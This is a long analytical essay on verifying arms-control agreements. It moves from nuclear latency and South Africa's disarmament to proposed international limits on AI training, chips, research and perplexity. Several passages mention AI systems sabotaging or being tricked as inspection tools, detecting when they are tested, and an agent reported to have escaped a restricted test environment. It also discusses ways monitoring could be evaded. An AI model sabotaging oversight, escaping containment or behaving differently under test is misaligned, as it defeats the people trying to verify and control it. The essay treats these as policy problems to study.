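Twenty-five years earlier, the American writer Jonathan Schell had treated the same ability to rebuild as the solution. According to New Paradigms Forum's *Learning to Speak Disarmament in the Language of Security*, the idea came from a 1978 conversation with William Shawn, his editor at *The New Yorker*, and Schell developed it in his 1984 book *The Abolition*. Governments would destroy their weapons but stay ready to make new ones. A government considering cheating would know that its rivals could rearm too, so it would gain nothing lasting.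 Factories would serve as the deterrent, as missiles do now. If the arrangement broke down, the world would be weeks or months from a nuclear war instead of minutes.

A hostile review in The New York Review of Books objected that Schell's proposal left everyone living under nuclear deterrence after all. Schell did not think that could be avoided. In a later essay, *The Power of Abolition*, he wrote that if Russia broke a ban, the United States could do nothing to stop it except return to nuclear arms. But he expected such a case to be rare, because great powers that had staked their safety on abolition would unite against any country that held out.

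### When would mutual latency be stable?

Whether Schelling or Schell is right depends largely on how far ahead a cheater could get. Suppose country A needs *a* days to rebuild its first weapon and country B needs *b* days. A starts in secret, B notices after *d* days, and B then starts at once. A's lead is

L = d + b − a.

Suppose states A and B would each need 90 days to rebuild a weapon they have given up. If A starts first and B notices and follows ten days later, A finishes ten days before B. For latency, the ability to rebuild, to deter A, that lead must be too short for A to do anything decisive. This requires similar rebuilding times, early warning and little to gain from being first by days or weeks.

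Unequal rebuilding times are dangerous even if both sides are watching closely. If B needs 180 days instead of 90, A's lead from cheating first grows from 10 days to 100. If B cheats first and A notices after ten days, A still finishes 80 days before B. B would have to hide its work for 90 days to finish at the same time as A. Christopher Ford, a former American arms control official, makes the same point in the Hudson Institute's *Nuclear Deterrence with Unusable Weapons*. A government that expects to rebuild more slowly than its rival has a reason to start earlier in any crisis, perhaps before the rival has decided to start.

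Late warning has a similar effect. If both countries need 90 days to rebuild but B takes 80 days to notice that A has started, A's lead is 80 days. If B finds out only when A announces a finished weapon, the lead equals B's rebuilding time. Two countries that could each rebuild in 14 days would face a lead of at most 14 days, compared with 90 days for the slower pair. But they would have less than two weeks to spot a violation, argue about the evidence and try to persuade each other not to race. Schelling feared hair-trigger plans for rebuilding, with practice drills that a nervous rival could mistake for actual rearmament.

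Even a short lead may be decisive if the other side's factories are easy to destroy. Suppose A is ten days ahead and can make another bomb every five days. It will have three by the time B finishes its first. If B can rebuild at only two places, and A knows where they are, A can destroy both before B has a bomb to retaliate with. If B has ten scattered sites, some will probably survive, and A has much less reason to attack.

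The scattered sites would have to be secret to be safe, but inspectors cannot check sites they don't know about. This transparency-security trade-off is especially serious for Schell's plan. Schelling noticed the same problem in proposals to store warheads away from their missiles, since inspecting the stores would show everyone where to aim. Ford thinks a country would have strong incentives to bomb its rival's rebuilding sites with conventional weapons.

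Ford also raises an objection that changing the timetable would not answer. Much of the argument for weaponless deterrence assumes that countries want nuclear weapons only to deter other nuclear weapons. A country losing a conventional war may want them to avoid defeat, and the prospect that its enemy will rearm too may not deter it. Schelling likewise asked whether any government would accept defeat without trying to build nuclear weapons.

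No group of nuclear rivals has ever disarmed together, so neither view has faced a real test. Schelling's scenario is convincing if countries can rebuild their weapons within weeks and some can do it much faster than others. It is less convincing as an argument for keeping existing arsenals, because he compared a nervous, disarmed world with the "nuclear quiet" of 2009, when he saw no sign of an arms race and good prospects for deep Russian and American cuts. Since then, the last treaty limiting those two arsenals has expired, and China has been adding to its own.

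### Can a weapon be uninvented?

Schelling and Schell both assumed that countries would remember how to make the bomb. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, challenged this in a 1995 article, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). They distinguished explicit knowledge from tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge, as they are quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to Build the Bomb*, is whatever people can put into words or symbols and therefore store and copy, for instance in computer files. Tacit knowledge is what people know how to do but have not managed to write down, such as riding a bicycle. It passes from person to person through practice and can die out if nobody practises. If building a bomb depends on tacit knowledge, a country that did no weapons work for perhaps two generations would have to reinvent the bomb, even if it still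 had the old drawings.

Their first evidence is the original American project. By 1943 physicists already understood the principle of an atomic bomb, and Eugene Wigner told his friend Edward Teller that designing one would be easy once the plutonium was available. Early plans for the Los Alamos laboratory called for 18 senior scientists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, it had a technical staff of about 3,000. Most of the unexpected work was engineering, such as casting high explosive into precise shapes without cracks or bubbles.

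MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly 50 current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers said their computer programs left out important physics, so they relied on judgement to fill the gaps. They considered a prediction of a bomb's power "pretty good" if it came within 25% of the actual result. A new designer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer had tried to put everything he knew into a secret textbook but gave up.

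The third kind of evidence comes from countries that tried to copy an existing bomb:

- The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs. It still took four years to build its own, slightly longer than the original project.
- Britain could call on more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos. It took five years, partly because its explosive castings shrank unevenly, and the team ended up filling the gaps with sticky tape.
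- Pakistan reportedly received a tested Chinese design, but needed several years to master the technique for compressing the uranium.

These delays don't measure lost skill alone. The Soviet Union and Britain also had to produce their own plutonium, which would have taken years even if they had known exactly how to build the rest of the bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit this, and point out that the designers they interviewed had a motive to stress the importance of judgement, since many opposed a ban on nuclear tests. They also accept that reinventing the bomb would be easier than inventing it, because a country would know that a bomb is possible and which approaches work. Some of the skills would also survive in the nuclear power industry and in factories that make armour-piercing weapons.

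Critics have a stronger reply in an American experiment from the 1960s. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, hired three young physicists who knew nothing about bomb design and asked them to produce a credible weapon from unclassified sources. They succeeded on paper, which suggests published knowledge is enough for a basic design. But they did not have to cast the explosives or machine the plutonium, which is where the Soviet and British teams got stuck. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that a group willing to accept a crude and unreliable bomb might be able to take short cuts.

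While the United States was not testing nuclear weapons, from 1958 to 1961, some senior designers left and the others came to trust their calculations more. When testing resumed, an underground explosion showed that they had badly underestimated how ageing affected the warheads. This is some evidence that even a three-year break in testing can worsen designers' judgement. But the laboratories kept working throughout, so it does not show how fast a whole country would forget how to build the weapons.

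MacKenzie and Spinardi claim only that lost skill would slow a return to nuclear weapons, giving other countries a better chance of noticing in time. But the formula for A's lead shows that the more skill honest countries lose, the greater the advantage of a country that secretly keeps a trained team. Suppose that after thirty years without weapons, the time a country needs to rebuild has grown from 90 days to two years. If one country has secretly kept a trained team and can still rebuild in 90 days, its lead over a rival that has not will be 650 days, even if the rival notices after ten days.

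Ford raises a related problem for Schell. He warns that former nuclear powers may find it "terribly hard to re-learn" weapons design after a long absence, in a passage quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back*. A country that doubts its ability to rebuild cannot rely on that ability to deter anyone. Governments could prevent this by keeping small teams in practice, but those teams would need monitoring.

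Research on "irreversible" disarmament mostly takes the other side and tries to make rebuilding as hard as possible. Members of the Nonproliferation Treaty endorsed the principle of irreversibility in 2000. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats it as a matter of degree and argues that a country has to "unmake" the whole system behind its weapons, including the materials, the skills, the institutions and the meanings people attach to the weapons. Schell himself moved in this direction. In his later essay, he accepts that nobody can entirely erase the ability to rebuild, but calls for further steps "below zero" after the last weapon is gone, ending with a law that makes possession a crime against humanity. Steps that slow rebuilding would weaken the deterrent he had proposed in 1984, unless they slowed every country equally.

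### South Africa

South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. In 1990 and 1991 its engineers secretly took apart six finished bombs and a partly built seventh. According to South African History Online, the government also destroyed an estimated 12,000 documents, and later accounts say it did so to stop any successor from rebuilding the bombs. South Africa joined the Nonproliferation Treaty in July 1991 and declared a large stock of highly enriched uranium. It did not say what the uranium had been for, and the treaty did not require it to.

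Olli Heinonen, a former head of inspections at the IAEA, writes in the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* that in September 1992 the agency reported "apparent discrepancies" in how much uranium-235 two South African enrichment plants should have produced. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk revealed the weapons programme and invited IAEA inspectors to examine it. Once they counted the uranium that had been in the bombs, the declared stock of highly enriched uranium matched what the smaller plant could have made.

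The American weapons engineer Robert Kelley investigated South Africa's bombs for the agency. Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, says this took only about 30 person-days in the field, while checking the uranium took hundreds. South Africa granted every request to visit a site, but it had agreed with the agency beforehand that inspectors would not ask about its foreign suppliers or about the aircraft and missiles that might have carried the bombs. As far as Kelley could tell, everything South Africa declared about the weapons was true.

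He could not be more certain than that, partly because South Africa had already destroyed most of the records. His first lesson is that a country should not destroy evidence before inspectors have analysed it properly. Burning the drawings makes a programme harder to restart, but it also makes it harder to prove that the programme has ended.

Monitoring then shrank in stages. For about a decade, the IAEA monitored the old weapons sites and equipment such as machine tools and presses, which South Africa had passed on to other industries. It stopped in 2004 because nobody was using the equipment for weapons and the agency had better uses for the money. It did not formally conclude until 2010 that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use or otherwise accounted for. South Africa could still keep hundreds of kilograms of weapon-usable uranium, enough for several bombs, for making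 medical isotopes. The ordinary inspections that cover this material, under the safeguards agreement South Africa signed in 1991, have no end date.

This is a good result, but South Africa was an easy case. It gave up its weapons by choice, the bombs were simple, and no rival was disarming at the same time and wondering whether South Africa was telling the truth. Libya was trusted less when it abandoned its nuclear programme in 2003, and had to surrender even a storage cylinder of uranium compound.

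The IAEA has also lost knowledge of its inspections in South Africa. In the late 1990s it lost its files on the day-to-day work, and the ones that turned up in 2008 were shredded. All the inspectors have retired, and many have died. Kelley doubts that the agency has kept enough of their experience to guide another such inspection.

### What fades and what remains

| What a weapons programme leaves behind | Does it fade by itself? | Can a government get rid of it? |
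|---|---|---|
| Skills of designers and machinists | Yes, over a generation or two | Partly, since related industries keep some of them alive |
| Factories and test sites | Slowly | Yes, and satellites can see the demolition |
| Tritium, the gas that boosts modern warheads | Yes, half of it decays in about 12 years | Yes, by not replacing it |
| Plutonium and enriched uranium | No, half of the plutonium lasts 24,000 years | Yes, but it may have hidden some |
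| Published designs and computer files | No | No |

Monitoring can relax most safely where the remains of a weapons program fade or where outsiders can see that they are gone. Bomb material does not fade, and outsiders cannot see that it is gone, so inspectors still check South Africa's uranium long after they stopped inspecting the old workshops. Published designs also last, but no inspector could remove them, and the designs are of little use to a government without bomb material.

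AI would be much harder to uninvent. A trained model is a computer file, and anyone with a copy and suitable chips can run it without the skills of the people who trained it. Deleting every known copy would not prove that there were no others, and a hidden copy does not decay or give off radiation. Some of the skill of training new models comes only from practice, but engineers would keep it as long as companies could train smaller, permitted models. Chips are the nearest equivalent to bomb material, because they are physical objects that few factories can make. They wear out, unlike plutonium, but better algorithms developed during a halt could reduce the number needed for a breakout. A country that secretly kept a finished model and enough chips might resume within hours, while a rival that had deleted its copy could need months to train another. A limit that takes effect before anyone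 has built the dangerous system avoids this problem, because nobody has a file to hide.

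## What would an agreement on AI have to watch?

Most proposals for limiting AI start with chips, because chips are the easiest ingredient to count. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips. Only a few companies, including Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, can design them, and only a few factories, mainly TSMC's in Taiwan, can make them. Most of these chips are in huge data centres, some of which need as much electricity as a power station produces. Satellites can photograph the buildings, and investigators could trace many of the remaining chips through the makers' sales records.

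The other ingredients leave fewer traces. A better training method may fit in a few lines of code, and anyone with access to a trained model can copy the file. The experiments behind a new method can also be small. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of the innovations in two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a team that wants to overtake the leaders eventually needs many more chips and becomes easier to notice.

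As with nuclear material, inspectors would have to check what the declared chips are doing and that nobody has a large undeclared stock. Counting chips does little to show what they are doing. A data centre can use the same chips to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions, and it looks the same from outside either way. This is why Vaynman and Volpe expected AI to fall in their "dead zone". Inspectors can recognise an AI chip fairly easily, but they have to get close to it, or put an instrument on it, to learn how it is being used.

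### A fixed ceiling on training

Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley have written a draft treaty around these facts. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want the United States and China to lead a coalition that stops anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe to do so, which they think could take decades. The treaty measures a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes:

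| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | Needs approval and monitoring, and may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Banned |

Training DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models that anyone could download in 2025, took about four and five times as many operations as the ceiling would allow. People could keep using such models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. The separate limit on further training would stop developers from getting around the ceiling by building on an old model.

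To make the first rule enforceable, a second rule bars anyone from keeping chips with more combined computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At half their rated speed, 16 H100s would need about four years to carry out 10²⁴ operations, so a single unmonitored group of that size is little use for a forbidden training run. But it would pass the monitoring threshold of 10²² operations in about two weeks.

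The coalition would find existing chips through sales records, power use, whistleblowers, intelligence work and inspections, and would track new ones starting at the factory. Under the treaty, anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove intent.

The treaty also restricts research, because better methods let developers get the same ability from less training. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed falls by two thirds each year, so a ceiling on operations alone would allow increasingly capable AI. They dislike restricting research and want to keep the ban narrow, with exceptions for specialised uses such as self-driving cars.

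Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their draft agreement the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections might leak secrets. They also accept that other members would have little time to respond to a violation, because the draft leaves chips in place so that people can keep using today's AI. A country could break out quickly by openly turning its data centres back to training. If governments scrapped the chips and the factories that make them, a cheat might need a decade or more to rebuild. The draft relies on the other members to stop a breakout, with sanctions at first and stronger measures if those fail.

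Some of the draft's assumptions may also be out of date. Scher and colleagues thought it would work if governments adopted it in 2025. They warned that once AI could do much of AI research, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would take more intrusive monitoring. Seven months later, Scher expected AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement took effect.

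### A ceiling that rises

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. The plan would let AI keep improving under supervision. It is a year-by-year story in which the American government makes only good decisions and everyone else behaves as they realistically might. In the story, an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

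The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres. Each side can send auditors to the other's sites and install monitoring devices there. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post by a contributor to the project, says these devices would take a year or two to get ready. AI research is public, so that no company can hide a dangerous discovery. Each side puts its newest computers where the other could reach them if the agreement collapsed. This reduces T, the payoff from an unanswered breakout, because a government that broke out would risk losing the machines it needed.

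From the early 2030s, both countries raise the permitted level of AI together. In the middle of the decade they stop at systems about as capable as the most brilliant people. They keep these systems in guarded data centres while they work on making a superintelligence safe. The plan allows roughly ten years for this work, though in the story they finish by about 2040.

The AI Futures Project thinks China would agree because it is losing the race and would welcome an enforced tie. That is plausible, but the side that is behind may also be the one that refuses to stop, as in one case of Roussel and colleagues' model.

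The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The rest could still provide a lot of computing power. If a country had the equivalent of ten million H100s, the missing 1.5% would be equivalent to 150,000. Running at half their rated speed, these could take less than four hours to carry out the 10²⁴ operations that the draft treaty forbids. Scher and colleagues insist that the danger depends on the number of chips that escape monitoring, rather than their share of the total.

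The two groups reach different conclusions partly because they want monitoring to achieve different things. The draft treaty is meant to prevent any large training run. The AI Futures Project assumes that China will hide as many chips as it can, and estimates that it would take more than a decade to turn them into a decisive advantage. If that is right, imperfect monitoring is good enough for an agreement that achieves its purpose before then, and the estimate of a decade matters more to the plan than the 98.5% figure. But the project's members had different intuitions about secret projects while they were writing, and they say they are still very uncertain.

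They also set a deadline because they expect any agreement to fall apart eventually, as New START and the nuclear deal with Iran did, and because they expect dangerous AI to need fewer chips as technology improves. Some of the equipment doesn't exist yet. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* calls for more work on modifying data centres so that they can run models but not train them. It also expresses hope for faster progress on lie detectors and on ways to audit AI without exposing private information.

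The plans differ most on research. Critics of Plan A argue that open publication would give any efficient new method to every secret project at once, and they want to stop researchers from sharing such ideas. Kokotajlo replies that the plan includes measures to slow progress in methods, and that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe. Secrecy could also leave only the American and Chinese governments knowing of a method that needs very few chips, and each could then use it without the other finding out.

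### Can inspectors check what researchers are doing?

In a 2026 paper, Scher takes the draft treaty's ban on research as given and examines how governments could verify it. The paper describes 28 methods in four groups and ranks them informally by their costs and benefits. Some of the methods, such as training researchers in the rules, only support verification.

| What governments want to check | Methods near the top of Scher's ranking | Main difficulty |
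|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | Whistleblowers, intelligence on likely offenders | A project may need few people and few chips |
| Declared companies | AI that screens all their code, resident auditors | Proving that the screening covers everything and that nobody has fooled it |
| Declared chips | Reviewing training runs for new methods, screening what people ask models to do | Covers only chips that inspectors have found |
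| Spread of dangerous models and methods | Stopping companies from building or leaking AI that can do AI research | Nobody can prove that a model lacks an ability |

Automated code review resembles the information barriers that engineers designed for nuclear warheads. An AI would read a company's code and tell inspectors only whether it had found something forbidden, such as a new training method. The company could keep its other secrets, which would ease the trade-off between transparency and security. But both governments would have to trust the AI. A clever user might trick it, and it might try to sabotage the inspection.

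Reviewing large training runs could also limit the damage from secret research. Suppose a small hidden laboratory discovers a better method. It would need many chips to get the full benefit, and most of the large data centres are under inspection. If inspectors find an undeclared method there, they know that somebody has been doing forbidden research. Such reviews don't help if the laboratory has enough chips of its own.

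To detect secret projects, Scher would rely mainly on people who know about them. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable AI, so intelligence agencies would have a limited group to watch and interview. Governments could also pay informants and offer their families asylum. The American securities regulator, for example, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

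Whistleblowing works best against large projects. If each of 200 people has a 1% chance of speaking out in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. If AI systems do most of the research and the project needs only 20 people, the chance falls to 18%. The Soviet Biopreparat network was far larger and still stayed secret for years, so each person's chance of speaking out may be below 1% in a closed state.

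Today a forbidden project needs both experts and chips. Once an AI can do the experts' work, the project will need only chips, and running a finished model takes far fewer of them than training one. Scher therefore considers secret data centres the hardest problem. However, governments could monitor AIs that do research much more closely than human researchers without raising the same legal and moral objections.

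A ban would discourage much research even where inspectors could not see it. Scher guesses that effort on the most advanced AI would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because companies and investors mostly obey the law, but calls the figure speculative. The threat of prison should deter companies and academics more than a team whose government has ordered it to cheat. Scher is unsure how easy it would be to verify limits on research, and warns that governments could use some of the verification methods for repression.

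### Limiting what AI can do

OpenAI's leaders have proposed limiting the capability of AI directly, using a measure called perplexity. A language model begins its education by learning to predict text, a stage known as pretraining. At each point in a passage, it gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually followed, then

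loss = average of −ln *p*, and perplexity = e^loss.

Lower perplexity means better predictions. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options. If it always gives the right token a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most modern AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict. He published the company's scores on 22 November, although they would help its competitors. The post proposes that developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross the first limit until they have reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

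Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want labs to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and would loosen the limits as safety methods improve. They say that OpenAI paused training and testing of its best models in September, after an AI agent escaped from a restricted test environment, and lost ground to competitors as a result. Common rules would keep a cautious company from losing ground in this way. But Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

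Measuring perplexity has one clear advantage over counting operations because it should reflect improvements in training methods, which let a developer build a stronger model without exceeding a ceiling of 10²⁴ operations. An employee of METR, which evaluates AI systems, made this point in a personal comment quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

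The main objection to a limit on loss is that pretraining is only the first stage of training. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected that loss does not measure the effects of this second stage. A limit on loss would therefore miss much of what makes models capable, and would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

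OpenAI's history supports Kaplan. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI's published scores show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although almost three years of rapid progress separate them. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Pretraining has since started to improve quickly again, so perplexity may be a better guide to the next few years than to the last three.

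Loss may also be easy to manipulate. In a comment on Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a developer could make a model worse at predicting text while barely harming the abilities the developer cares about. Davidmanheim agrees that this is possible but thinks most other measures would be easier to manipulate.

Even honestly reported scores are hard to compare, because companies cut text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100. If one company divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their average losses are 1.0 and 0.8, and the second model looks more advanced. Davidmanheim says that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple limit on average loss would restrict Anthropic first. Measuring loss per word or per character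 would remove this bias, and OpenAI staff quickly said they were open to such adjustments.

A limit on results also lets companies keep developing better methods while staying below it. They could comply fully and still become able to exceed the limit within a few weeks, which is another form of latency. Testing is also harder to enforce. An inspector can find a data centre from outside, but can measure a model's perplexity only with the developer's cooperation, and can't measure it at all if nobody has declared the model. Perplexity might help governments or companies decide what to allow inside monitored data centres, but they would still have to count chips to know whether there were other data centres.

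### Who decides what the evidence means?

Under the draft treaty, a technical body proposes changes to the limits, and an Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, can veto the changes. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can tighten a threshold at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. If researchers discovered a method that made the ceiling of 10²⁴ too high, either government could veto a lower one.

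Critics complain that Plan A lacks decision procedures of this kind. The two countries are supposed to raise the ceiling at the same rate and at the same time, but their governments could disagree about whether a system is safe enough to justify the next step. Other countries have no real vote. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* praises parts of the plan but predicts that an attempt to follow it would fail to achieve its authors' aims.

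Every proposal here is also open to the criticism that officials can explain away the evidence monitoring produces. Suppose an AI screens a million changes to companies' code each year and wrongly flags one in a thousand. If two of the changes are real violations and it catches both, inspectors will have about 500 false alarms for each real violation. People will have to decide which alarms to pursue, and their governments may prefer not to find a violation that would end the agreement. Tests of a model's abilities are no more conclusive. Scher says an unexplained improvement can only show that inspectors should look further, partly because some models can now detect when they are being tested.

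Neither the American nor the Chinese government has publicly offered to let the other's inspectors into its data centres. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, Axios reported. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while the Chinese account said that AI should stay under human control. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included that promise.

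## Does monitoring get harder as technology advances?

Inspections that can catch a breakout in time when governments sign an agreement may be too slow a few years later. An agreement on AI is especially vulnerable to this because chips become more plentiful and training methods improve while it is in force. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* models how long two countries could keep up a pause under those conditions.

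### A shrinking response window

The two countries agree to stop improving their AI for 36 months. The follower is six months behind the leader. Both continue safety research, and their stocks of chips double every six months. If the follower secretly resumes development, the leader has to notice and restart before the follower catches up. The response window is therefore the time the follower needs to catch up, minus any time the leader needs to restart.

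At the start of the pause the follower would need 12 months to catch up, even though it is only six months behind. About 81% of its initial progress comes from learning what the leader has already done, and it has less left to learn as the gap closes. If research speeds were constant, its catch-up time would be

ln(1 + u)/δ,

where δ is the share of the remaining gap that it closes each month by learning from the leader, and u is its initial progress from this source divided by its progress from its own research. With δ = 13% and u = 3.9, the answer is 12 months. A follower that learned nothing from the leader would need only six, because it must already have been keeping pace through its own research.

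The gap between the two countries stays the same while both comply, but a country that breaks out later can use more chips. Gan assumes that quadrupling the chips used for research doubles the speed of research, so each year of the pause doubles the speed of the follower's own research. The follower's catch-up time falls to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two.

### What deters, and what each side will pay

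Let *m* be the number of findings per month that inspectors would make, on average, if a breakout were under way. The chance that they make at least one within a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−mw). Gan's example sets T = 3.2, C = 2.5, R = 1.0 and S = 0.6 for both countries. By the rule for a single choice, the chance of detection has to be at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or 32%. That gives a lower bound on monitoring:

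m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] = 0.383.

With a 12-month window, *m* must be at least 0.0319, or about one finding every 31 months.

The upper bound comes from the cost of monitoring. Each country pays 27*m* for monitoring, in the same units as the payoffs. It gains 1.5 by choosing restraint over a race, so it won't pay for more than 1.5/27 = 0.0556 findings per month. The two bounds are equal when the window is 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months. With a shorter window, enough monitoring to deter a breakout would cost each country more than it gains from restraint.

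| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (findings per month) | Value of restraint after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so both countries would still pay for monitoring at month 18 but not at month 24. The agreement stops being worth its cost at month 18.9. If the inspectors instead kept their effort at the starting level, their chance of catching a breakout in time would fall from 32% to 17% by month 24.

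### What changes the date

| Change to the example | Last month in which both would still cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader takes two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Chips double every three months | 10.9 |
| Both do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as many chips as the leader | Never |
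| The two are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The two are equal, and a six-month lead is decisive | Never |

If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts almost to the end. After month 31.8, a new breakout could no longer catch up with the leader before the leader is due to restart.

Shared safety research helps because it makes restraint safer and so more valuable. In Gan's illustration, it cuts the risk of catastrophe under the agreement by about a third. This raises C from 2.5 to 2.6, which makes cheating less tempting and both countries willing to pay more for monitoring. The critical window falls from 6.89 to 5.44 months.

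A follower with as many chips as the leader needs only 4.4 months to catch up at the start, even if it is six months behind. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, and neither side would pay for that much. If monitoring cost half as much, a window of 3.45 months would be enough for the agreement to begin. Cheap monitoring therefore matters most to close rivals, who are also the most likely to fear each other.

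### How far to trust these dates

Month 18.9 is not a forecast. Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and Gan also chose the cost of monitoring for illustration. The date is very sensitive to T, the payoff from an unanswered breakout. If T rises from 3.2 to 4.0 and nothing else changes, the critical window becomes 12.5 months and the agreement cannot start. If T were 20, closer to what people usually mean by a decisive advantage, the countries would need a window of almost four years.

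The model also sets a low standard for monitoring. With a 32% chance of detection, cheating is no better than complying on average, but a government that cheated would still succeed 68% of the time. A country that feared for its survival would probably want better odds. Catching half of all breakouts would take 0.058 findings per month at the start, slightly more than either country would pay for. Catching 95% would take 0.25, about four and a half times the most either would pay for.

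A race remains an equilibrium even when both bounds leave room for an agreement, so the model shows when cooperation is possible but not that it will happen. The 12-month window is based on the assumption that a temporary lead would be decisive, but the cheater in the simulated pause described earlier gained a lead and later lost it.

The example also uses milder risks than the AI scenario on which Gan based the model. In that scenario, a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to answer a breakout by restarting is not credible. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough to make the threat credible, but the growth in chips ends the agreement at month 10.4. If a race has only a 28% chance of ending in catastrophe, the threat is credible from the first day, but the agreement is worth so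 little that it lasts only until month 0.1. If monitoring cost half as much, it would last until month 5.3.

Gan leaves out false alarms and the secrets that inspectors might learn, both of which would make agreement harder. The model also covers one review of the agreement at a time and omits the prospect of later renewals, which could make cooperation easier.

### What would freezing the chips do?

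The catch-up time shrinks because chip stocks grow, so governments could stop it from shrinking by freezing those stocks. Gan's equations then give a constant catch-up time of about 15 months, so a country that complied for ten years would have as much warning as on the first day.

This works only if training methods stand still too. Suppose permitted research keeps making training more efficient, and each doubling of efficiency helps a breakout as much as twice the chips would. If efficiency doubles every eight months, the same equations give these dates for the end of cooperation:

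| | Methods stand still | Efficiency doubles every eight months |
|---|---|---|
| **Chips double every six months** | Month 18.9 | About month 9 |
| **Chip stocks are frozen** | No end date | About month 27 |

Freezing chips helps a great deal, but without limits on research it only delays the point at which monitoring fails. A freeze would also be expensive, because ordinary customers use the same chips.

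Plan A, the proposal for supervised AI development through the 2030s, lets production of robots and computing power grow up to fourfold a year, according to a rule quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong. Growth at that limit would double production every six months, the rate in Gan's example. The reviewer sees "plenty of uncertainty" about how risky that growth would be. If Gan's equations are extended to month 60, the length of the planned stop in Plan A's story, the follower could catch up in about one month.

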